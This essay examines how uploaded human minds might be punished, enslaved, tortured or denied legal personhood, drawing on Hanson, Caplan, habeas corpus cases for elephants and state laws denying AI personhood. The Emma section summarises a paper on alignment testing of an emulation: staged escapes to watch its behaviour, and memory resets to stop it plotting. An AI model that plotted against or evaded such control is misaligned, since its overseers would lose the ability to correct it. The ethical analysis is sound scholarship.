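Courts could imprison an upload for centuries without inventing a new punishment. Courts in the United States already impose sentences of hundreds of years on people who will die after a few decades. Sandberg noted that life extension would make these sentences much more severe than the judge intended, although a strict retributivist might answer that 1,000 years was always supposed to mean 1,000 years. The same would happen if a prisoner became an upload that did not age, because the upload would have to live through a term that the judge had meant as symbolic.

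The legal scholar Adam Kolber argued in a 2009 article, *The Subjective Experience of Punishment*, that the severity of a punishment depends partly on how the offender experiences it. He imagined two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime and spend the same time in identical cells. Sensitive finds prison a torment, while Insensitive only dislikes it. Kolber argued that anyone who justifies punishment by the suffering it causes has to admit that Sensitive's punishment is harsher. By this measure, a government could not excuse an accelerated sentence by saying that it lasted less than a day.

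Kolber's critics reply that punishment consists of losing one's liberty and being publicly condemned, however much distress this causes. But an upload might experience 1,000 years in prison in less than nine hours of real time. If it would otherwise have spent that day living at normal speed, it has lost less than nine hours of freedom, so on the critics' view its sentence looks very light. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that experience has to count for something.

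Measuring punishment by experience could also be used to justify making an upload suffer more. Roache asked whether we should use technology to "calibrate" punishments so that everyone who received one had a similar experience. With an upload, an operator might be able to do this by increasing Insensitive's distress until it matched Sensitive's. Kolber's comparison does not require that, because a court could use experience only to limit punishment, by reducing the sentence of anyone who suffered unusually badly.

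In *Vinter and Others v United Kingdom*, decided a few weeks before Roache's post, the European Court of Human Rights held that a life sentence is inhuman or degrading unless the prisoner has a prospect of release and a possibility of review. The court reasoned that the grounds for holding someone can weaken as he changes, and that a prisoner with no hope of release has no way to atone. It noted wide international support for a first review within 25 years. In 2017 it accepted that English law met its standard.

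A fixed term of 1,000 years isn't formally a life sentence, but a court that followed *Vinter* could hardly treat it as milder than one. At a million times normal speed, the upload would have served 25 subjective years after 13 minutes. Reviewing the case every 25 subjective years would mean 39 hearings during the sentence. The upload would be paused or slowed down for each hearing, so the sentence could not be over by the evening.

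### Which copy is guilty?

A court would also have to decide whether the upload was the person who committed the crime. If scanning only copied a murderer, the government would be punishing someone who remembered the murder but did not commit it. If the scan destroyed the brain, the government would also have executed the murderer, perhaps in a country that had abolished the death penalty.

Memory alone cannot make someone guilty, since people can have false memories of crimes. A better argument for punishing the upload is that it continues the character and intentions that led to the murder. On this view, guilt depends on when the mind was scanned. A copy made after the murder would be guilty, but one restored from a backup made years earlier would be innocent, even though it might be capable of the same crime.

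Suppose an upload committed a murder and then made nine copies of itself. All ten would have an equal claim to be the murderer. Sentencing each to 30 years would produce 300 years of punishment for one crime, but sentencing only one would let the other nine go for no good reason. Neither result is proportionate. A court could restrict all ten if they were dangerous, but it would need to justify this as protecting the public and lift the restrictions on any that changed.

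A very long prison sentence raises the same problem even with only one instance. HuffPost UK's *In The Future Prisoners Could Be Made To Literally Serve 1,000 Year* quotes Roache telling Aeon that a body living for 1,000 years might contain a succession of different persons. After 600 years, an upload might remember nothing of its crime and have little in common with whoever committed it. An operator could reset the upload to keep its memory of the crime fresh, but each reset would also erase any remorse it had developed.

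### Copied workers

Employers would have a more ordinary reason to control uploads. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson forecasts an economy in which uploads, which he calls "ems", do nearly all the work. As long as a copied worker earned more than its hardware and electricity cost, somebody would gain by making another copy. The growing supply would push wages down until they barely covered the cost of running a worker. Hanson's uploads therefore work most of the time, and most are temporary copies deleted after a short task. He doesn't expect them to be miserable, because they need not be hungry, ill or in pain, and could have excellent entertainment and a comfortable retirement.

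Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan asked in a review for Econlib (2016) why the owners of these workers wouldn't threaten them with hunger, pain and sudden death. Free workers quit if an employer hurts them, but slaves cannot. Stalin's nuclear scientists feared execution if they failed to build a bomb, and Caplan thinks the fear motivated them powerfully. In a later post, Caplan (2016) set out his reasons for expecting most uploads to be slaves:

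1. Most people would not see uploads as human, so the law would not either.
2. At the start, humans would choose whose brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up in.
3. Leaving aside morality and law, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that employers don't know what they are capable of.
4. Copying would remove this ignorance. An employer could give a few dozen copies life-or-death incentives, see how well they performed, and threaten every other copy with horrible pain if it did worse.
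5. The arrangement would last, because owners would have chosen docile people to copy and would have little reason to fear a rebellion.

Caplan calls this a great outcome, because he doubts that uploads would be conscious and expects humans to become fabulously rich. He thinks the workers would feel no more pain than "paper in a paper-shredder". His attitude is some evidence for the first step, because it shows that someone can accept that a worker behaves exactly like a person and still see nothing wrong in threatening it with torture.

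### Hanson's reply

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says we have no good reason to expect most uploads to be slaves, though he has never claimed that none would be. Threats of pain seem to work mainly for routine, physical labour. Employers who want workers to think carefully, take the initiative or persuade others use different incentives. Hanson suggests comparing uploads with the few hundred most productive people alive, and doubts that torture would make such people more productive in the long run.

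In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson describes "full control", in which an owner dictates a slave's actions and enforces them with pain, as on a galley or a plantation. Owners of skilled slaves often found it more profitable to leave them some discretion and let them keep part of what they earned, sometimes enough to buy their freedom. Hanson expects most upload jobs to be complex, so he thinks full control would suit few of them. For the other jobs, he argues, an owner could get as much from a free worker who owed him money. Poverty once drove people to sell themselves into slavery, but a poor upload could instead save money by running more slowly.

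Some of Hanson's history is unreliable. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) called some of Hanson's statements "simply wrong", and began with his claim that slaves were usually a minority, about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. The 1860 census counted almost four million slaves in the slave states, about a third of those states' population. This weakens Hanson's suggestion that slavery is naturally marginal, but does not affect his argument about which jobs suit slavery.

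Hanson also concedes that the threat of pain probably did make plantation slaves more productive, that owners would find it easier to monitor uploads and stop them from escaping, and that attitudes to slavery could change. His most important concession is that if slavery were legal and one productive upload became a slave, copies of it could fill every job that suited slavery. Slave owners in earlier societies had to capture, buy or raise each person they enslaved.

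The two economists also disagree about how the first uploads would be created. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson points out that early scanning would destroy the brain, so the people scanned must either have expected good treatment or have been killed against their will. Those who volunteered would be talented, well paid and able to bargain. But they could bargain only before the scan. Afterwards, each would exist as a file, and the company holding it could be sold, go bankrupt or change its policies.

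### When slavery would pay

Hanson's forecast of low wages gives another reason to doubt Caplan's. Suppose, with invented figures, that an upload costs $20 an hour to run and does work worth $200 an hour. An owner who refuses to pay it keeps up to $180 an hour. If copying drives the going wage down to $20.02, the owner saves only two cents an hour by keeping a slave, and would spend more than that on guards and monitoring. A commenter on Hanson's post made this point about wages barely above subsistence, and added that if free and slave labour cost nearly the same, even a slight preference among customers for free labour would drive slavery out of the market.

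The motive to enslave uploads would therefore be strongest at the beginning, when they were scarce and valuable. Legislatures would also have had the least time to protect them then. Later the motive would fade, but even an upload that was free to leave might have to work nearly every waking hour to pay for its electricity.

Owners would also find it difficult to supervise workers who ran much faster than they did. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that a human owner who checked once a day would see typical uploads about once every three or four years of the uploads' time. He compared them to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries, who could not have been closely controlled. Their managers would have to be uploads as well, and he expected those managers to sympathise with their staff. An owner could prevent this by running everyone at normal speed, but would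 then lose the advantage of fast workers.

Caplan's prediction that owners would choose docile workers also weakens his prediction that they would torture them. He may be right about one or the other, but the more successfully owners selected workers who were content to serve, the less reason they would have to hurt them.

### Selecting for obedience

Copying would let an organisation select for loyalty much more precisely than any employer can today. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. The abstract of his Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), compares these groups to social insects. A worker bee that dies defending the hive does not reproduce,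 but its close relatives do. Similarly, an upload might accept deletion if copies of it would carry on with the same goals.

Altair and Sotala explain that most of the advantages of a superorganism come from the ease of copying uploads and preserving individuals with useful traits. An organisation could test thousands of candidates, keep the one that stayed loyal under every temptation, and run copies of it everywhere. It could then reset each copy to its tested state before experience changed its loyalties. A group whose members never went on strike, leaked secrets or asked for a share of the profits could outcompete one whose members did.

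Shulman worried mainly about what such groups might do to everyone else. He thought they could override human values, but that their unity might also help solve problems that require global coordination. It is less clear whether the workers themselves would be victims. A worker who truly shares her employer's goals and regards deletion as a minor loss may have little to complain about. But an organisation that found her by testing thousands of people would have to decide what to do with the rest. It could avoid the expense of running minds that had refused to obey by storing them indefinitely or deleting them.

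Hanson doubts that employers would want so much docility. He found that psychologists associate docility with agreeableness, which helps in most jobs, but even more strongly with neuroticism, which does not. That evidence comes from people who can resign, so it may not apply to uploaded workers who can't, because their owners' main complaint would be that they want to leave.

### Emma, who is wronged without malice

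Researchers could abuse an uploaded mind while trying to make it safe. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) imagines a company, OpenMind, that builds a brain emulation called Emma in 2080. Governments have restricted other forms of advanced AI after a series of disasters, and OpenMind hopes emulations will solve humanity's most pressing problems. It wants to be sure Emma shares human values before it sells her work to the public.

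OpenMind starts from an average of thousands of volunteers' brain scans, which at first produces almost no coherent thought. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, Emma's mind resembles dreaming or psychosis. After another million years or so, she can think clearly, and safety testing begins.

| What OpenMind does | Why | What it means for Emma |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her believe that she has escaped | To see how she behaves when she thinks she is free | She cannot trust anything she perceives |
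| Causes fear and stress when she has unwanted thoughts | To remove dangerous goals | She suffers until she stops thinking them |
| Simulates betrayal, exclusion and bereavement | To check that her values survive hardship | She grieves for losses that the company staged |
| Erases her memories and restores earlier states | To prevent plotting and keep her productive | She loses her past over and over |
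| Deletes unsuccessful versions | To improve the product | Many distinct persons may die |
| Makes her averse to examining her own values | To stop her from changing them | She cannot question what the company has done to her |

This stage lasts about 10 million subjective years, or just under two years of outside time. OpenMind then tests groups of copies for about another 10 billion subjective years before releasing Emma without restrictions. It prepares special editions for armies and totalitarian regimes.

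No one at OpenMind sets out to be cruel. Each step is something a careful engineer might do to a program, and regulators require some of them as safety measures. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in the process, including deception, brainwashing, confinement, unpaid work and the destruction of unsuccessful versions. They argue that OpenMind can't excuse the destruction as self-defence, because many of those versions were too confused to threaten anyone, and if the later ones were dangerous, that was because the company had created them knowing the risk.

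Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such minds until developers have solved these problems. Their argument is about how easily each wrong could happen. They do not claim that training such a mind ethically would be impossible or that Emma is a typical case.

Emma isn't strictly an upload, because she isn't a copy of one person. A faithful upload of an adult would already have values and be able to think, so its makers could skip the millions of years of repairs. But early scans would probably contain errors, and engineers might correct them by trial and error on a mind that could feel each attempt. A company would also want to test an upload before letting customers use it. Bradley and Saad's case therefore applies best to the first uploads and to those sold as products.

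Researchers already treat simulated brains as free of the usual limits on experiments. Bradley and Saad cite a 2024 study in which Jung and colleagues used a supercomputer to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. Jung and colleagues mentioned in passing that virtual interventions, unlike experiments on patients, had no limitations. This attitude is almost certainly harmless with present models. If it lasted until models could suffer, researchers could abuse them without ever deciding to be cruel.

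The short story *Lena* (2021), by qntm, is written as an encyclopedia article about the brain scan of a researcher named Miguel Acevedo. People copy the scan and put it to work for decades, largely because it wakes up cheerful and cooperative. The article describes his treatment in the neutral tone of a software manual.

Commercial pressure does not always lead to suffering. For many office tasks, OpenMind finds that Emma works best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. An employer who made her believe this would be deceiving her for profit, but would also have a financial reason to keep her in a good mood.

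### Threats and interrogation

A criminal who stole a copy of someone's mind could threaten to torture it unless the original paid. The original would not feel the torture, but might care about the copy as much as about a twin. If the original paid, the criminal would gain nothing more by carrying out the threat. A convincing fake of the copy might work just as well, since fraudsters already get money from families by faking a relative's voice over the phone. A cautious original might ask questions that only a real copy could answer, but the criminal could get the answers without hurting the copy.

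If the original person refused to pay, torturing the copy would use computing power and bring in no money. The criminal might still do it out of spite, or to frighten future victims. Paying would not reliably end the threat either, because he could keep the file and demand more. Ransomware gangs also struggle to prove that they have deleted stolen data, and many victims pay them anyway. Extortion is therefore a realistic motive for stealing and threatening an upload, but a weaker one for tormenting it.

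An interrogator would have more to gain, because copies could overcome a weakness of torture. People in pain say whatever they think will stop it, and the questioner often can't tell which answers are true. In 2014 the US Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA's "enhanced" interrogations were not an effective way to get intelligence. With 100 copies of a prisoner, an interrogator could question each one separately and compare their answers. Copies that told the truth about an address would give the same one, while copies that made one up would often give different ones. If the secret was a password, the interrogator could try each answer.

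The interrogator could use the same method without inflicting pain. He could question the copies kindly, or trick them into thinking they were talking to a friend, then compare their answers and reset them as many times as he liked. Roache notes that interrogators sometimes use constant or fluctuating light so that prisoners lose track of the time of day and come to depend on their questioner. An upload's interrogator could do this perfectly. He would have a strong reason to deceive and disorient the upload, and would need to hurt it only if it resisted everything else.

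### Reasons to expect decent treatment

Hanson argues that an operator who wanted good work would have to consider the upload's motivation. Customers might also prefer to buy from companies that treated uploads well. Sympathy might matter more. Caplan believes that people often pass up profitable cruelty. He argues in another Econlib post (2016) that the United States would not enslave Canada even if it were profitable, and that few Americans would consider it. But he doubts that this sympathy would extend to uploads.

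His comparison with farm animals may be too pessimistic. An upload could remember its children, phone them and ask for help. Its family might campaign for it, and journalists could interview it. People who hoped to become uploads would have a selfish reason to support laws that protect uploads, and some of these people would be rich and influential. Bradley and Saad cite a survey in which younger people were more concerned than older people about suffering in AI systems, so attitudes may already be changing.

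History is less reassuring. Enslaved people could speak, had families and were plainly human, yet slavery was legal in much of the world for centuries. People also feel less sympathy for victims they don't see. An upload that spoke to the public every day would probably be safer than one that checked invoices on an isolated server, even if the same company ran both.

### A few cruel operators

None of these reasons would restrain someone who wanted an upload to suffer. In a 2020 essay on malevolent actors, David Althaus and Tobias Baumann examine people with high levels of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and sadism. They argue that such people have sometimes gained great power, as several twentieth-century dictators did, and that advanced technology could make the consequences much worse. Bradley and Saad argue that OpenMind wrongs Emma partly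 by exposing her to sadists and totalitarian regimes.

A torturer might believe he was acting justly. Jan Mikkelsen, another reader of Caplan's post, imagined a religious group that obtained a copy of someone it considered a sinner and put the copy in a simulated hell. The group would have no economic incentive, so its behaviour would be hard to predict from costs and prices.

Researchers use the term "s-risk" for an event that would cause far more suffering than has ever existed on Earth. Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor discussed such risks in 2017, including the mistreatment of simulated minds. Baumann distinguishes incidental s-risks, where suffering is a side effect of something like cheap labour, from agential ones, where somebody intends it. The incidental kind has a stronger basis in incentives, because many operators could have the same reason to cut costs. Deliberate torment on that scale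 is conceivable, but nobody can estimate its probability from past behaviour, because people have never been able to copy a victim.

Copying also means that most uploads could be abused even if most operators are decent. Suppose that, out of a million operators, 999,999 each run one upload and treat it well, while one sadist tortures ten million copies. About 91% of all uploads would then be victims of torture. In the past, large-scale cruelty needed guards, clerks and soldiers, any of whom might refuse. The sadist would need none of them, but would still need enough computers to run ten million minds.

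## Would existing law recognise an uploaded mind as a victim?

Torturing an uploaded mind would not necessarily be a crime against it. No court has had to decide what an upload is, and most of the law against violence, captivity and forced labour protects persons. An entity is a legal person if the law treats it as a holder of rights or duties. Companies are legal persons, but in most countries animals are not.

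American law has no general test of who counts as a person. Martin's *Three Prong Bundle Theory* quotes a former judge, Katherine Forrest, who wrote that there had never been a single definition. It also cites the law professor Nadia Batenka, who complains that the usual tests are circular. For example, courts have treated the ability to sue as a sign of personhood, although only a person can sue. A judge in a case about an upload would probably start by looking for the nearest existing legal category.

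### Where a court might place an upload

| If a court treated the upload as | The law would protect | The main gap |
|---|---|---|
| The original, still alive | Everything the original had, including liberty, property and marriage | The original is probably legally dead, and several copies could claim to be her |
| A new person | Its life and liberty | It would start with no money, nationality or family |
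| An animal | Its freedom from cruelty | Owners may confine and sell animals, and the definitions require a living creature |
| Property | The owner, against theft and damage | Nothing restrains the owner |
| Personal data | The person whom the data describe | These rights usually end at death |
| A service under contract | Whoever pays for the hosting | The upload is not the customer |

An upload would gain most if the law treated it as the original person, but this would be hard to achieve. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, and a person whose brain no longer exists is legally dead. Her marriage ends and her property goes to her heirs. *The Right to be Uploaded* (Muzyka, 2013) notes that if the upload counted as the same person, nobody would inherit anything, because the owner would still exist. Her heirs would therefore have a financial reason to oppose the upload's claim to be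 her.

Calling the upload a new person avoids that dispute but could create a gap in the criminal law. New York's homicide law defines the victim as "a human being who has been born and is alive". A new person who began as a file might not count as having been born, even though the original person was.

If the original survived the scan, the law would have to decide how to divide one person's life between the original and the upload. Muzyka considers three arrangements. The upload could stay paused until the original dies. It could live under the original's guardianship for three to five years and then become independent. Or it could count from the start as an adult descendant, with the same surname but no share in the original's property or positions. Muzyka points out that under guardianship, the upload of a five-year-old could become a legal adult while the original was only ten. Guardianship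 would also give the original power over someone who might know all her secrets. The third arrangement is the fairest, although the upload would lose a home and savings that it remembered earning.

Muzyka also considers treating uploads like human remains, which the law protects from desecration. This would protect public decency and the family's feelings. The family could still store a dead relative's upload, run it only on occasions such as birthdays, and keep it indefinitely, and the upload would have no legal right to object.

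Data protection law would give an upload little protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about an identifiable "natural person" and leaves data about the dead to national law. The UK's Data Protection Act refers to a "living individual". If the scan killed the original person, most of these rights would have ended before the upload first ran. If she survived, she would hold the rights, including a right in many circumstances to have data erased, which she could use to demand the deletion of an upload that wanted to live.

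### Why ability might not be enough

In *The Law Of The Upload*, Marinotti and Lubin (2024) doubt that an upload would win legal recognition by showing that it could do whatever a person can. They base their argument on *Upload*, an Amazon comedy series from 2020 in which dying people move into a virtual resort. The hero, Nathan, accepts the terms of the hosting company, Horizen, while dying on a hospital trolley. His girlfriend pays the bills and controls what he wears, eats and buys.

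JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction*, a shorter version of the argument, assumes that an upload is as capable, conscious and creative as a living person, and uses copyright to test whether this would matter under present law. The US Copyright Office registers a work only if a human being created it. In 2020 a court in Shenzhen recognised rights in stories written by an AI program called Dreamwriter, but gave them to Tencent, which had made the program. In the series, Horizen likewise owns whatever its uploads create. An upload could therefore have no claim to a book it wrote, even if it wrote as well as it did when it was alive.

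Contract law might not help either. Hosting companies would probably use contracts of adhesion, standard forms that the customer must accept or refuse as a whole. In California, defeating such a contract requires both unequal bargaining power and terms that are "overly harsh" or "one-sided". Marinotti and Lubin argue in JURIST that a court that did not regard the upload as a person would not count its mistreatment as harshness, so the terms would stand. The upload could not sue if the host broke its own terms. The paying customer could have the upload altered or frozen, and might end its existence by cancelling a subscription.

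This is probably too pessimistic about the contract. California law asks whether the terms were unconscionable when the parties agreed to them, and the customer was then still alive, lying on a trolley. His estate could bring the claim, and a judge could find that the terms were harsh to him. But the likely remedies are a refund or the removal of a clause, and neither would free an upload that the court still regarded as part of the service.

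### Could the original's consent bind the upload?

Suppose Ana agrees before her scan that a company may reset her upload every week and make it work to pay for its hosting. The upload wakes, remembers signing, and objects.

If the upload is Ana, it has her contracts as well as her property. But living people cannot sign away everything. A court may order someone to pay damages for breaking an employment contract, but will not normally force her to do the work. Patients can withdraw consent to treatment. In England, someone who has refused a treatment in advance can change her mind at any time while she has mental capacity. The right to liberty is similar, as the German clinic case showed.

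If the upload is a new person, it never signed the agreement, and remembering the signing does not make it a party. Ana could not bind it either, just as parents cannot contract a child into lifelong service. Her signature therefore gives the company what it wants only if the upload is not a person, and in that case the company would not need the upload's consent.

Her consent could still matter in other ways. If the upload is legally Ana, it might owe the hosting fees she promised to pay. She might also have asked the company to restrain the upload if it woke confused or suicidal. Some psychiatric patients make similar plans that ask doctors to override what they say during a future episode of illness. These plans apply only while the patient lacks capacity, so someone other than the operator would have to judge whether the upload lacked capacity.

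Current rules on consent may also be a poor fit for a mind without a body. In *To Die, To Sleep No More*, Dent (2026) argues that these rules are closely tied to bodily integrity, and explores the problem through a short story about Harry Heskes, a dead man whose mind persists in deep space. An AI called Lucy needs his permission to use his data, and concludes that he is capable of consenting. When he turns away without answering, she records a refusal, so nobody may analyse the data. Dent stresses that having once been alive is not enough to give Harry the capacity to consent.

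A similar rule for uploads would require an operator to ask the running upload for consent, regardless of what the original person had signed, and to treat silence as a refusal. It would also need to forbid the operator from resetting the upload and asking again.

### Happy the elephant

The closest existing cases come from the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American nonprofit that has repeatedly asked judges to release chimpanzees and elephants through habeas corpus, a procedure in which a court makes a captor justify a detention. Habeas corpus would suit an upload well because it can be used against private captors as well as governments.

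Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The zoo housed her apart from its only other elephant because the two were hostile to each other. The project's experts described elephants as self-aware animals with long memories and empathy, and the zoo did not seriously dispute this. The project argued that such a complex animal had a right to liberty and should go to a sanctuary. It did not claim that the zoo had broken any animal care law.

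New York's highest court rejected the petition in June 2022 by five votes to two. Chief Judge DiFiore wrote in *In the Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny* that habeas corpus protects "the right to liberty of humans because they are humans", which made intelligence and emotion irrelevant. An upload could argue that it is human, or at least has a human mind, but the opinion also declined to extend personhood "beyond living humans", so the upload would also have to show that it was alive.

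Some of the majority's other reasons would help an upload. An upload could keep promises, pay taxes and answer a lawsuit, so DiFiore's observation that animals cannot take on legal duties would not apply to it. She distinguished companies, which are legal persons, partly because nobody can hold a company in custody. That reason would not exclude an upload, because an operator could hold one.

She also reasoned that habeas corpus normally leads to immediate release, whereas the project wanted only to move Happy from one enclosure to another. An upload would also have to be moved to a new host, since it can't exist without one. But moving it to a host it was free to leave would end its captivity, which moving Happy to a sanctuary would not have done.

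The majority also feared "an enormous destabilizing impact on modern society". If Happy could use the writ, people might bring petitions for pigs, cows, dogs and laboratory animals, and the judges saw no clear place to stop. A rule limited to copies of human minds would have a much clearer boundary, but it could still produce a huge number of cases if one operator had made a million copies.

Judge Rowan Wilson dissented from DiFiore's opinion. He thought the majority should have asked whether the detention of Happy, an elephant, could be so cruel that a court should examine it. He noted that courts had once used habeas corpus for enslaved people, whom the law classed as property, and for women and children, who had almost no independent legal existence. He reasoned that a captor's legal title had therefore never been a complete defence. He would have weighed the value of the confinement to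 the captor and society against its effect on the captive.

Judge Jenny Rivera based her dissent on autonomy. Russell and Mann (2022), in *New York Court of Appeals Roundup*, describe both dissents as arguments about autonomous beings. DiFiore objected that Rivera had not defined the term, and called the comparison between an elephant and enslaved people "odious". That complaint would be weaker for an upload, which would remember being a person the law already protects.

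Verdict's *New York's High Court Rejects a Habeas Corpus Petition* (2022) calls the majority's reasoning "largely circular". The criticism has some merit, because saying that only humans have the right since they are human does not explain why being human is the test. The article also suggests that two dissents on a state's highest court made the argument for granting an elephant habeas corpus harder to dismiss as absurd. Wilson, one of the dissenters, has since become New York's chief judge, according to Nonhuman Rights Project's *Five Highlights of the Happy the Elephant Dissents*, though this does not change the precedent.

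### The Colorado elephants

The project tried again with Missy, Kimba, Lucky, LouLou and Jambo, five elderly African elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The trial judge dismissed the case even though he accepted that the elephants would be better off in a sanctuary. He accepted this because he had to assume at that stage that the project's evidence was true.

Six justices of the Colorado Supreme Court agreed with him in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025), and the seventh took no part. They held that habeas corpus in Colorado depends on a statute that allows "any person" to apply. They consulted dictionaries and the state's general definition of a person, which includes individuals, companies and any "other legal entity", and concluded that the legislature had meant human beings. An elephant's intelligence and sociability made no difference.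 The court reasoned that if legislators had wanted to take the extraordinary step of letting animals sue, they would have said so plainly.

Colorado's approach is less promising for an upload than New York's. New York's judges define the scope of the writ, and the legislature cannot abolish it, so a later court could extend it. A Colorado judge would start with the dictionary definition of "person" and might never consider the evidence about what the upload remembers or feels.

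Courts outside the United States can reach different conclusions from American ones. In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to a chimpanzee named Cecilia, who then moved to a sanctuary in Brazil. A court willing to grant habeas corpus to a chimpanzee would presumably hear an upload's case.

### Who could go to court for an upload?

A captive upload might have no way to contact a lawyer. Colorado's statute allows "some person on his behalf", known as a next friend, to sign the petition. The US Supreme Court held in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990) that a next friend must explain why the prisoner cannot appear and must be truly dedicated to the prisoner's interests. The next friend of an upload with no outside connection would easily meet the first requirement.

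There could be a dispute over who should act as an upload's next friend, the person who sues on behalf of someone who cannot. According to the Colorado Supreme Court, the trial judge in the elephants' case refused to accept the Nonhuman Rights Project as next friend because it had not shown that it could speak for the elephants better than the zoo could. An operator that had hosted an upload for years might likewise claim to know it best. A wife or brother who had known the original could answer that argument much better than a campaign group could.

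Another copy of the same upload would be the best-informed next friend, because it would know what the captive valued and feared, at least until their experiences diverged. But it would itself need legal personhood to appear in court. A living original would already be a legal person, though she might have reasons not to come forward, such as a share of the operator's profits.

James Somerset's slavery case shows how much can depend on outsiders. In 1771 he was chained on a ship in the Thames, and his owner planned to send him to Jamaica for sale. His three godparents had to act before the ship sailed. They applied for habeas corpus, and Lord Mansfield ordered his release the following year. An upload's supporters might have only a few days before its operator finished sending the file abroad, and an operator could delete the file in seconds.

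Some uploads would have no family to bring a case for them. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights allowed an organisation to bring a case for Valentin Câmpeanu, a young man who had died in a Romanian psychiatric hospital with no relatives or guardian. The court made an exception because otherwise nobody could have held Romania to account. An upload without family or a guardian would be in a similar position, if it had rights under the European Convention at all.

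The Convention protects "everyone", without defining the word. In *Vo v. France* (2004), the court considered whether this included a fetus and left the question largely to individual countries. It might well do the same with uploads.

### Laws that protect living animals

The victim of a crime does not have to bring the case, because the state prosecutes. New York punishes people who torture animals even though animals are not legal persons there. An upload would have difficulty getting the same protection, because New York's cruelty law, which DiFiore quotes, defines an animal as "every living creature except a human being". This definition would exclude an upload that a court accepted as human, and any other upload would still have to qualify as a living creature.

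Animal-research law has the same limits. The EU's Directive 2010/63 applies to "live non-human vertebrate animals" and "live cephalopods", such as octopuses and squid. The UK's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 protects "any living vertebrate other than man" and any living cephalopod. Neither would cover a human upload, because both exclude humans and require the animal to be alive.

An emulated mouse would have a slightly better case, because it clearly would not be human. But under the UK Act an animal stops living when its circulation permanently ceases or its brain is destroyed, so slicing up a mouse's brain to scan it would end the mouse's legal protection before the emulation began. A judge might notice that the Act exists to limit pain and distress, and that an emulation could feel both, but courts are reluctant to stretch a criminal statute to punish someone its words do not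 cover.

Legislators have widened these laws before. The 1986 Act originally protected only vertebrates, and the UK added the common octopus in 1993 and other cephalopods later. Ministers can add further invertebrates without a new Act, but an emulation is not an invertebrate, so protecting one would take a decision by Parliament.

### State laws that deny personhood to AI

Several American states have legislated in the opposite direction. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or passed bills denying AI consciousness, legal personhood or moral status. Idaho was the first, in 2022, followed by North Dakota and Utah. The table compares the wording of Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024), the Tennessee law tracked in FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025), and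 a pending bill, Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*.

| State | Operative words | Would they reach an upload? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (2022) | "artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood" | Yes, if a court counts it as AI or as an object |
| Utah (2024) | Courts and legislators "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI or an inanimate object | Probably |
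| Tennessee (2026) | "Person" does not include AI, "a software program, computer hardware, or any type of machine" | Almost certainly |
| Ohio (bill) | AI includes software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Very probably, if it passes |

East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* reports that the sponsor, Tammy Nichols, wanted to stop campaigners from using personhood to increase protection for animals and natural features. At the hearings she also brought up a tree that owns itself and a robot brothel, but Idaho's legislators were not thinking about uploads.

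Utah's law does not define "artificial intelligence", so a lawyer could argue that an upload's intelligence is natural because it developed in a human brain and engineers only copied it. The lawyer might add that recognising the upload as the original person would not grant personhood to software, since the original was already a person. But the law also covers inanimate objects, and it forbids courts to "recognize" personhood as well as to grant it. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged the law in court, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional.

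*Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an essay comparing AI with embryos, notes that the same state's homicide law includes an unborn child "at any stage of its development". A Utah court could therefore have to protect an embryo that has no brain but refuse to recognise an upload, even one able to testify. Supporters of the law would answer that protection should depend on membership of the human species, not mental ability.

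Tennessee's statute, which became law in April 2026, comes closest to describing an upload. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the sponsors' reasons as AI candidates for public office, robot chief executives and deaths linked to AI companions. According to LegiList's *SB 837* (2025), an earlier draft defined a natural person as a living member of the human species. The Senate removed that definition but kept the reference to software. The new definition of "person" applies throughout the state's code, so it would presumably affect who can be the victim of an assault as well as who can sue.

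Ohio's bill would go further and declare AI "nonsentient" by law, although philosophers and neuroscientists have not settled whether AI can be sentient. Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI consciousness 94 to 2 in March 2026, but the bill seems to have stalled. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Representative Maynard hopes to bring back some of his AI proposals in later sessions.

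None of these states can override the federal constitution. The Thirteenth Amendment says that slavery shall not "exist" in the United States, and its ban does not mention persons. Campaigners relied on it in 2011 when they sued SeaWorld in the name of five orcas, but a federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2012, holding that the amendment protects only humans. A working upload with a human past would have a better argument than an orca, but it would still need a judge who was willing to treat it as human.

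### Should the law extend personhood to uploads?

The strongest reason to extend personhood to uploads is that it would let victims act for themselves. An animal depends on a prosecutor or a charity to notice its suffering and care about it, but an upload could, if the law allowed it, describe what had happened, choose a lawyer and refuse a settlement.

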